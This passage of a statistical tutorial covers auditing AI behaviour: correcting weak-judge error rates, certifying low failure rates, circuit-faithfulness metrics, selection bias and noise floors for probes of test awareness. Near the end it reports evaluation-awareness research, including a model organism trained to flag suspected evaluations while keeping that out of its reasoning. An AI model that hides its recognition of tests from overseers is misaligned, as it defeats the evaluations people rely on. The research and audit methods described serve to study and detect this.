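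An interval 96 points wide always contains the true win rate because it excludes almost no possible values. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46 in the calibration samples, and dividing by J does the most harm when J is this low. Raw judge scores did even worse in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, where their intervals never contained the true win rate.

### Do the error rates carry over?

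PPI++ has the smaller variance, but it requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under study. An auditor measuring sensitivity to a rare behaviour will usually break this requirement by collecting harmful examples on purpose. If half of the calibration set is harmful and the true rate in the audit is 0.1%, PPI would give 5.6%, and PPI++ with λ fitted to the calibration set would give about 10%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.1% on average, since it uses only the sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on the mix of examples. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan–Gladen, and their simulations confirm that it stays unbiased when the base rate shifts.

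The argument assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets of answers. Fiedler tested the effect of measuring those rates on one model and reusing them for another. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

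| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the raw error and kept the wrong sign. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ gave the right winner but overstated its lead, and even its interval did not contain the true value.

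Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. These figures were a clear warning sign in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. A calibration set can be too small to reveal a difference in error rates that is large enough to reverse a close comparison.

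The rarer the behaviour, the larger the relative error caused by a small change in the judge's specificity. If a new version of a model writes in a style that lowers specificity from 0.99 to 0.985, and the true rate stays at 0.1%, an auditor who corrects the measured rate with the old error rates will report 0.66%. Detecting this half-point drop in specificity would take thousands of harmless examples from each version.

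### A gate that flagged nothing

False alarms are the main error in the example audit, but a judge with low sensitivity misses real cases. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares automated quality checks with human review of full transcripts for an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated system caught two (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automated gate flagged no conversations.

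The judge had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the cart or order confirmation, but the scoring form had no category for such faults, and 113 of them ended up under "brand voice". None of the notes reached the gate, because its developers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The zero therefore reflects how the system was connected more than what the judge could detect.

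When a classifier flags nothing, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen correction is specificity − 1, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a gate's reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They present this as an illustration because they didn't measure specificity and their sensitivity figure is based on recurring problems instead of individual turns.

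They also argue that a zero flag rate can't bound the true rate without human data. That is correct for this gate, but a zero can bound the true rate if the auditor knows a minimum sensitivity for the defects in question. Zero flags in 100 independent conversations imply, with 95% confidence, a flagged share below 3.0%. The true rate can't exceed the flagged share divided by the sensitivity, so it is below 3.3% if the sensitivity is at least 0.9, below 15% if it is at least 0.2, and has no bound if the sensitivity is zero.

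Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently labelled 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. All of the corrections above treat human labels as correct, so any undercount by the labellers would carry over to the corrected rate.

### Working with bounds on the judge's errors

The argument used for zero flags also works for any flagged share. In the example audit, a flagged share of 1.09% and a sensitivity of at least 0.8 imply a true rate of at most 1.36%, whatever the specificity. If the sensitivity is 0.90 and the auditor can show that the false-alarm rate is at least 0.8%, the upper limit falls to 0.32%. The lower limit is zero unless the auditor can rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 1.09%.

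Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, produce a single estimate by finding the combination of true rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that makes the observed human and judge labels most probable. They restrict the two error rates to set intervals, which by default are 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. This stops a small labelled sample from producing implausible error rates, but introduces some bias if the true error rates lie outside the intervals.

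In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method lowered mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that estimated error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. The theory covers only error rates fixed at single values. The practical version uses intervals taken from the same labels, so the evidence for it is experimental.

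The theory shows that the bound on the false-alarm rate matters most when the behaviour is rare. For small mistakes in the fixed values, an error in the false-alarm rate causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal error in the sensitivity, where θ is the true rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, that factor is 999.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes an auditor only needs to show that the rate is below some limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into a limit on the flagged share using the same straight line, α′ = Jα + (1 − specificity). They then lower it to allow for uncertainty in the flagged share and in both error rates. For a 5% risk of certifying a model that is at the limit, the model passes if its flagged share is below

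$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\frac{\alpha^2\,s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0}}$$

where s₁ and s₀ are the estimated sensitivity and specificity, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless calibration examples, and n is the number of answers that only the judge has scored.

In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the test kept false certifications at about the intended 5%. When the judge was accurate, it certified good models more often than a test based only on the human labels. Tests based on PPI usually did even better, but Feng and colleagues prefer their own test because it shows how the judge's errors affect the result.

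When a behaviour is rare, the allowance for uncertainty can lower the limit on the flagged share so far that even a model that never misbehaves fails. Suppose the auditor in the example wants to certify a rate below 0.5%, which converts to a limit of 1.45% on the flagged share. With 200 harmless calibration examples, uncertainty in specificity typically lowers that limit to 0.29%. A model that never misbehaved would almost always fail, because false alarms alone would give it a flagged share of about 1%. With about 1,340 harmless examples, it would pass roughly half the time. If people instead labelled 598 random answers and found none harmful, that alone would support the claim with 95% confidence, and a model that never misbehaved would always pass.

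Feng and colleagues describe their control of false certifications as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. They warn that the test's bell-curve approximation may be imprecise for rare failures, and suggest using exact binomial limits instead.

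## How do ratios, absolute values and picking the strongest result distort small effects?

Researchers who trace a behaviour to particular parts of a model often divide by a small number, as auditors do when they correct for a weak judge. They may also take the absolute values of noisy scores and keep only the largest. Both of these last two steps can make weak effects look stronger than they are.

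Their basic tool is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version that differs in a crucial detail, then repeats the clean run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. A large change in the output suggests that the component matters. An edge is a connection between two components, and its score estimates how much the output changes when only that connection carries the corrupted value.

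A circuit is a small set of edges that researchers believe produces a behaviour. To test one, they ablate the rest of the model by replacing its activations with corrupted or average values. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's effect that remains.

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "John and Mary went to a shop, and John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". The effect is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

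### Dividing by a small effect

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on two prompts.

| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.6 | 300% |
| Mean | 2.1 | 2.1 | 195% |

The circuit produces an effect of 3.6 on the first prompt, where the full effect is 4, and 0.6 on the second, where the full effect is 0.2. These are 90% and 300% of the full effects, so the average percentage is 195%. Dividing the circuit's mean effect by the mean full effect gives 100%. The average percentage is higher because the circuit's error of 0.4 on each prompt is a tenth of the first effect but twice the second.

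With fᵢ for the full model's effect on prompt i and cᵢ for the circuit's, the ratio of means is a weighted average of the individual ratios:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i f_i}=\sum_i\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}\cdot\frac{c_i}{f_i}$$

The first prompt therefore counts 20 times as much as the second, whereas the mean of ratios counts them equally.

More prompts won't necessarily stabilise the mean of ratios. If the full effects follow a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1, about five prompts in 10,000 will have an effect within 0.001 of zero. An error of 0.4 on any of them changes its ratio by at least 40,000 percentage points, which moves the average over all 10,000 prompts by at least 4 points. Larger samples contain effects even closer to zero, so the average never converges.

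The ratio of means does settle, although it has a small bias of about

$$\frac{R\,\sigma_f^2-\sigma_{cf}}{n\,\mu_f^2}$$

where R is the true ratio, μ_f and σ_f² are the mean and variance of the full effects, and σ_cf is their covariance with the circuit's effects. The bias is close to zero if the circuit's errors are unrelated to the size of the full effect. If the circuit's effects don't track the full model's at all, and the full effects have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is about 16% too high with 100 prompts and 1% too high with 1,600.

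### What happened with the IOI circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the faithfulness score of GPT-2's IOI circuit depends on how it is calculated. The team that found the circuit had divided its mean logit difference by the full model's and reported a faithfulness of 87%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. On a few prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands.

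The score also depended on the replacement activations. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts, and Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts in that set. The original team had used about seven prompts per sentence template.

Noise in the average is a likely reason. An average over seven prompts still has a seventh of the variance of a single activation, and because later layers are nonlinear, this noise can shift the circuit's average output. The shift should shrink roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of prompts. As this explanation predicts, Miller and colleagues also found lower faithfulness than with mean ablation when they replaced activations with those from a single corrupted prompt (n = 1). The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole components but not when they ablated edges.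 A circuit tested with seven prompts per average may therefore look worse than the same circuit tested with a hundred.

Other choices mattered too, such as whether to ablate components or edges, and whether to ablate them at every token. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports the score closest to 100% will tend to make the circuit look better than it is.

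### Are extreme scores a defect of the circuit?

Miller and colleagues were concerned that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argued that such a circuit's very high scores may partly offset its very low ones, and recommended checking the worst cases as well as the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher consider most of this variation harmless in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). They define a circuit's effect as the change in its output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and measure unfaithfulness as the distance between faithfulness and 1. In one test, GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb, and they found a separate circuit for each prompt. Unfaithfulness was low for most prompts from the same template, but about 20 for one. For that prompt, it was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 for some larger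 circuits, although adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model.

High unfaithfulness scores usually occurred on prompts where the full model's effect was near zero. The gap between circuit and model, before dividing by that effect, tended to be smaller on those prompts. Both patterns generally held across three tasks and two small models, so the extreme scores come largely from dividing by a near-zero effect.

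The circuits may still be somewhat worse for weak effects. Wu and colleagues found that when the full effect was small, the absolute edge scores were spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of their total. They explain this by proposing that the most important edges strengthen disproportionately as the effect grows. Small background scores that don't depend on the effect could produce much the same pattern, because positive and negative scores would cancel in the output but not in the sum of their absolute values.

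### Which average should a researcher report?

Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of means for two reasons. Most circuit-finding methods average each edge's score over prompts before choosing edges, so they look for a circuit that explains the summed effect, and the ratio of means measures that. This ratio also keeps a few near-zero effects from dominating the result.

Averaging the individual ratios has the advantage of counting every prompt equally. An auditor may care most about prompts where a behaviour is barely visible, and the ratio of means gives these almost no weight. The ratio of means also lets errors cancel, so in the two-prompt example it gives a perfect score to a circuit that is wrong on both prompts.

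When some full effects are near zero, the ratio of means is the better main figure to report, but it should be accompanied by a measure of the individual errors, such as the average absolute gap divided by the average full effect. In the example this is 0.4/2.1, or 19%, which shows the errors without giving the second prompt undue influence. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) avoids ratios by averaging the absolute or squared gap. Noise adds little to these gaps, because both outputs come from forward passes on known prompts.

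### Signed scores and their sizes

Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge. Faster methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. EAP-IG first averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted prompts. With either method, researchers usually average the signed scores over prompts and keep the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values.

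They could instead take the absolute value of each score before averaging. The next table compares the two orders for three imaginary edges with 400 prompts and bell-curve noise. The noise could come from the choice of corrupted prompt or from the gradient approximation.

| Edge | Absolute value of the average | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.2 on every prompt, σ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
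| No effect, σ = 1.5 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| Effect of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, σ = 1 | 0.04 | 1.17 |

Averaging first ranks the weak, consistent edge above the edge with no effect, but it misses the third edge, whose effects cancel. Taking absolute values first picks up the third edge but ranks pure noise above it. Neither order is enough to find all the edges that matter.

If effects have opposite signs in different kinds of prompt, a researcher can average the signed scores within each kind. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for verb agreement fell into two groups, by prompt template, that shared almost no edges, so grouping prompts matters even when no signs cancel. In one case, using a circuit from one prompt on a prompt with a different template switched the model's preference from the correct plural verb to the singular. It is less clear how often the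 signed scores of individual edges cancel in real models.

When the sign varies unpredictably, the researcher can score each clean prompt against two independently chosen corrupted prompts and average the products of the two scores, as with split-half products. For the edges in the table, these averages would be about 0.04, 0 and 1. An error shared by both scores, such as a consistent error in the gradient approximation, would still bias the average.

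Other measures can't be negative even without an absolute value. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. Because it can't be negative, it has a noise floor too, and an unimportant edge with a noisy replacement value can get a high score. It can also become infinite if the software rounds a probability to zero, which Wu and colleagues observed with Pythia-160M.

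Shi and colleagues also average absolute changes, but they measure the noise floor. They remove one edge from a circuit and record the average absolute change in the circuit's score. They then add a random path to the circuit and measure the change from removing one of the new edges, which they assume to be irrelevant. If removing an original edge changes the score no more than removing irrelevant edges usually does, they call it unnecessary. They found such edges in the IOI circuit and in a circuit for predicting a year later than one in the prompt, but not in circuits for repeating earlier text and completing code documentation. The comparison works only if the random edges are about as noisy as the original ones, because noisier random edges would raise the floor and make useful edges look unnecessary.

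### Why the strongest edge looks too strong

Averaging the signed scores removes most of the noise in each edge, but choosing the largest average favours edges whose remaining errors are large by chance. Suppose a model has 10,000 edges with no true effect and independent bell-curve errors. The largest average will be about 4 standard errors from zero, and the strongest 100 will be a mean of about 2.9 standard errors from zero. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by one common way of counting, so its largest average would be about 4.3 standard errors from zero under the same assumptions. Correlated errors would make these distances somewhat smaller.

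Selection also exaggerates real effects. If one edge has a true effect of 3 standard errors and the other 9,999 have none, the real edge has only about a 16% chance of ranking first. It usually needs an upward error to beat the strongest of the others, so when it does rank first, its measured effect averages about 4.5 standard errors, 50% above its true effect.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe the same problem in studies that focus on statistically significant results. They define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. For an unbiased estimate with normally distributed noise and the usual 5% significance level, this ratio rises quickly as the effect gets weaker.

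| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of a significant result | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.12 |
| 2 | about 50% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 |

The first exaggeration ratio comes from Gelman and Carlin, and the others follow from the same formula. In one of their examples, a survey, attractive parents appeared to have daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. If the true difference were 1 point, which Gelman and Carlin consider far too high, a statistically significant result would overstate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

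A stricter threshold reduces the number of false findings but makes the exaggeration worse. Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 10,000 edges, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.6 standard errors. An edge with a true effect of 3 standard errors has a 6% chance of passing, and when it passes, its estimate is on average about 66% too high. At the 1.96 threshold, the exaggeration would be 9%.

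Choosing the layer or feature with the highest score also inflates the result. If probes on 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.60, and their measurement errors are independent with a standard error of 0.03, the best layer will score about 0.66 on average. Errors from neighbouring layers are probably correlated because the layers process the same prompts, so the real inflation would be smaller.

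Researchers can remove this bias by choosing an edge on one set of prompts and estimating its effect on another. The errors in the second set had no influence on the choice, so the expected value of the new estimate is the edge's true effect. An edge with no effect that scored 4 standard errors on the first set has an expected score of zero on the second, provided the researcher doesn't take the absolute value.

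Splitting an existing dataset in half makes the selection less reliable. In the example with one real edge, the chance of ranking it first falls from 16% to about 3%. Many circuit studies generate their prompts from templates, so researchers can often use all the existing prompts to select an edge and generate new ones to estimate its effect. But new prompts from the same templates won't show whether the edge matters in other templates.

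### How much do circuits change when the data change?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the selected edges are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks, including IOI and verb agreement. In their main test, bootstrap resampling, they drew 100 new datasets from each original dataset, allowing prompts to repeat, and reran the whole circuit search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

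With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the ratio was below 1.

The selection can be unstable even when averaging makes such scores quite precise. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.0 and 0.9, and each edge's score on each prompt has independent noise with σ = 1. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is only 0.1, but the weaker edge ranks higher in about 24% of datasets. If the circuit has room for only one of the two, it will include the wrong one in those datasets.

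Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives the average index between pairs of circuits from bootstrap resampling.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
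| Predicting a later year | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The index averaged 0.561 overall. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's edges would have an index of only about 0.03, so the search does find something repeatable.

Newly generated datasets gave a higher average of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799, though the paraphrasing average leaves out verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrap resampling, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

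Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. But bootstrap resampling imitates drawing a new dataset of the same size, so it shouldn't produce much more variation than new datasets do. On IOI with Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test and only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone can hardly explain that gap. The datasets may have differed in size or content.

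Wu and colleagues found almost separate circuits for different templates when they compared circuits for individual prompts. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets, which may explain why they found stability under paraphrasing. If each dataset contains a similar mixture of wordings, the average scores can stay similar even when the model uses a different circuit for each wording.

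Changing the method also had large effects. For the year task on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit under each of seven settings and compared them with the most typical one. Summing EAP-IG scores over prompts produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the typical circuit was 0.571. Taking the median instead lowered the index to 0.086, yet the sum and median circuits each disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts. Similar performance is therefore weak evidence that two methods have found the same edges.

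Only 464 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small appeared in any of the 330 circuits found for the year task with many combinations of settings, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can make a circuit with a stable core look unreliable if its weaker edges keep changing.

A better scoring method can reduce some of the instability. EAP-IG weights every step between the corrupted and clean prompts equally, even if an activation changes mostly in one step. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each step by how far the activation moves. They prove that EAP-IG can rank two independent contributions to the output in the wrong order, a systematic error that more prompts wouldn't fix. In tests on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they weren't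 consistently more faithful.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations in the table reaches it. They also recommend justifying the chosen settings, testing how the circuit changes under others, and varying the strength of the corruption.

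Bootstrap stability doesn't rule out selection bias, because every resampled dataset comes from the same original prompts. If an edge with no true effect scored 4 standard errors above zero by chance in the original data, its resampled scores will centre on 4 instead of zero. About 84% of them will exceed 3, so the edge will look stable until someone scores it on new prompts.

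## How can an audit tell a weak effect from its own noise?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a probe for test awareness reads higher on benchmark prompts (set A) than on prompts from ordinary users (set B). The readings here are invented, and the floors and probabilities are calculated from them assuming bell-curve noise. Prompt length and luck account for most of the auditor's first result, even though it looks convincing.

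### From the question to a noise floor

The auditor first has to state the quantity to be estimated. Here it is how much higher the average score is for prompts like those in A than for prompts like those in B, at whichever of ten layers has the largest true gap. Each layer has its own probe, already trained on other prompts, and scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 200 prompts in each set, the standard error of the difference at one layer is √(2/200), or 0.1.

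The target is a signed difference between averages, so the auditor averages the token scores within each prompt, averages the prompts within each set, and subtracts one set's average from the other's before looking for the layer with the largest difference. If the layers had independent errors, picking the highest layer separately for each prompt would raise both averages by about 1.54 standard deviations of the noise. If that standard deviation were 20% larger in set A than in the other set, this alone would create a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations.

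| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest difference over ten layers | 0.30 |
| The same, after matching prompt lengths | 0.18 |
| The same, with shuffled labels (average) | 0.15 |
| Layer chosen on half of the prompts, difference measured on the rest | 0.03 |

The naive difference of 0.30 is three standard errors from zero, so an ordinary test at one layer gives p = 0.003. But the prompts in A are longer, and in this example the probe's scores drift upwards over the course of a prompt. When the auditor redraws set B to match the prompt lengths in A, the difference falls to 0.18.

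To find the noise floor, the auditor randomly splits all 400 prompts into two groups of 200 and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layer. Over many such shuffles, the largest difference averages 0.15 and is at least 0.18 in 31% of them. Each prompt keeps all ten of its scores, so on real data the shuffles would also preserve any correlation between layers. The groups have to stay at 200 prompts each, because with 50 each the floor would be 0.31.

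For the last row, the auditor uses half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to measure the difference, then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two results. The average is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.11.

### What shuffled labels can and can't show

Shuffling the labels matters even more if the auditor trains the probe on the same data, because a probe with enough inputs can fit even random labels. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a probe with 107,520 inputs, trained on shuffled labels, reached an AUROC of 1.000 on its training data and 0.492 on test data with the real labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. It measured accuracy on held-out examples and reran the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to find the scores the procedure produces by chance.

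Even with no real signal, a probe's best layer may score above 0.5 AUROC. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrained probes for correct medical answers on shuffled labels. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer averaged about 0.56 across 16 combinations of model and writing style, and reached 0.622 in one. The real probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, above all of these shuffled-label scores, but a real score of 0.60 at the best layer would have been very weak evidence of an effect.

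The remedy is to choose the layer again each time the labels are shuffled. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, does this by taking the maximum over layers for each shuffle, after subtracting the accuracy that superficial features achieve. For probes fitted by least squares, the predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the matrix needs computing only once. Logistic probes must be refitted for each shuffle. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) kept the fitted scores fixed while shuffling the labels and had no separate data for choosing the layer. It acknowledges both problems and makes no claims of statistical significance from those tests.

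The right shuffle also depends on what the audit is testing. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) measured how often a probe ranked a harmful request above its harmless twin. Shuffling the pairs, so that each harmful request was compared with a different harmless request from the same category, still gave scores between 0.71 and 0.88, because the probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in general. The probe on Qwen 2.5 32B scored 0.929 on the true pairs, which is far above the 0.5 expected by chance but only 0.049 above its shuffled score of 0.880.

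Shuffling doesn't detect confounding. In the invented audit, only about 1.3% of shuffles would reach the original difference of 0.30, so the length artefact would have passed the test. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about probes on brain recordings. A label permutation tests whether the result depends on the labels, but the labels may still correlate with something irrelevant. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) checks for confounding before any probing. Its software calculates how well each visible nuisance variable predicts the label and rejects the dataset if one predicts it too well. It treats an AUROC of 0.428 the same as 0.572, since a probe can exploit a relationship in either direction.

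Random directions are a weaker control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that random directions separated test prompts from user conversations no better than chance at any layer of six models. A trained probe could still have separated the two sets by learning a difference in topic or layout.

### Adding a known signal

The shuffled data show what the analysis reports when the true difference is zero. To see how it responds to a real effect, the auditor can add a fixed amount to one shuffled group's scores at one layer and run the analysis again. Repeating this for several amounts gives the response curve.

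| Difference added at one layer | Average of the largest difference | Average split-half result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

When an effect is weak, the largest measured difference overstates it and the split-half result understates it. The split-half result is unbiased for the layer the auditor chose, because the auditor measures that layer on fresh data, but that layer often isn't the one with the largest true difference. With an added difference of 0.1, the auditor picks the right layer in only 25% of splits and measures pure noise in the rest.

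On these curves, the observed 0.18 and 0.03 both correspond to a true difference of about 0.11. The auditor should report this estimate with a wide range, because the curve for the largest difference is nearly flat at the bottom, so observed values between 0.16 and 0.20 correspond to true differences between about 0.05 and 0.16. The data are also compatible with any true difference from zero to about 0.33, at which a result of 0.18 or lower would occur only 5% of the time.

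The curve also depends on where the auditor adds the signal. If the true difference were the same at all ten layers, picking the wrong layer would do no harm, and both results would imply a difference of about 0.03. An auditor who doesn't know how the signal is distributed across layers should draw the curve for more than one distribution and report how much the answer changes.

Adding numbers to the scores tests the averaging and the selection, but not whether the probe detects test awareness. Adding the probe's direction to the activations doesn't test that either, since it raises the score whatever the model believes. To test it, the auditor needs prompts or models in which test awareness varies by a known amount.

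### How many examples does an audit need?

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, varied the signal in this way on real models. They studied probes that detect references to gender, race, religion and age. They mixed texts containing an explicit reference with neutral texts in known proportions, and called the share of texts with a reference the purity, α.

When every text had a reference, the probes scored an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of six models and four attributes, even though the models' class separations ranged from about 8 to 40 times the noise. At a purity of 30%, with 300 texts, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73. Testing a probe only on obvious cases therefore overstates how well it will work on ordinary text, and can't rank models.

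Their theory predicts the AUROC from the purity and the separation s, the distance between the two classes of marked texts measured in units of noise. Neutral texts lie halfway between the classes and carry no information about the label. The best AUROC that any classifier can reach is then

$$A(\alpha)=\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

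The terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text has a reference. If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, the AUROC measured on n test examples, half from each class, scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). An audit therefore needs at least

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})^2}{3\,[A(\alpha)-0.5]^2}$$

test examples, where δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm and γ is the accepted risk of missing a real effect. Each z is the point on the standard bell curve with that share of draws below it. For risks of 5% and 20%, the two values are 1.645 and 0.842.

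An auditor could use the same formula to plan a test-awareness audit, with purity as the share of prompts that contain a cue suggesting either a test or real use. Suppose the smallest separation of interest is 1 and 30% of the prompts contain a cue. The best possible AUROC is then 0.581, and the audit needs 6.18/(3 × 0.0815²), or about 311 test examples. It would need 31 if every prompt had a cue, and about 2,730 if only 10% did.

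These are minimums, because the formula assumes a perfectly trained probe. In Hai and Li's simulations of weak signals, real probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the predicted purity to detect the effect. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the purity, so this is equivalent to needing four to six times more examples than the formula predicts.

Cross-validation, which trains and tests on rotating parts of one dataset, further increases the number of examples required. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random features with no information about the labels. When they split the same data in five ways and treated the results as independent, they got false alarms in 22% to 37% of tests, instead of the intended 5%. Increasing the assumed standard deviation by 40% lowered the rate to 2–4%, but it nearly doubles the number of examples required, an increase that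 a single held-out test set avoids.

A null result from a smaller audit reveals little about the model, and Hai and Li argue that it should be called "underpowered," not "unbiased." Switching to a more flexible probe is unlikely to help. On their real data, a small neural network scored a median of 0.015 lower than the linear probe, and another nonlinear method scored 0.068 lower.

Hai and Li's supposedly neutral texts also contained a signal. A probe trained on explicit gender references separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female jobs in neutral sentences about professions, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. This signal did not affect the main experiment because the labels there were random. When Hai and Li instead made the labels partly follow the stereotypes, the AUROC levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 at low purity rather than falling to 0.5. An auditor who plans a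 study by counting explicit cues can therefore misjudge both the signal and the AUROC floor.

### A model with known test awareness

Test awareness is harder to label than a reference to gender, because nobody can see whether a model recognised a prompt as a test. Asking the model changes the input, and the model may not recognise a benchmark question as a test. Proxies for test awareness can also move in opposite directions. When the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time and its predecessor 12.5%. Without being asked, however, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases and its predecessor in 11.0%.

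Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that marks when it believes it is being evaluated, which provides the missing label. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular property so that they can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that print a section sign (§) when they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning while still printing the sign.

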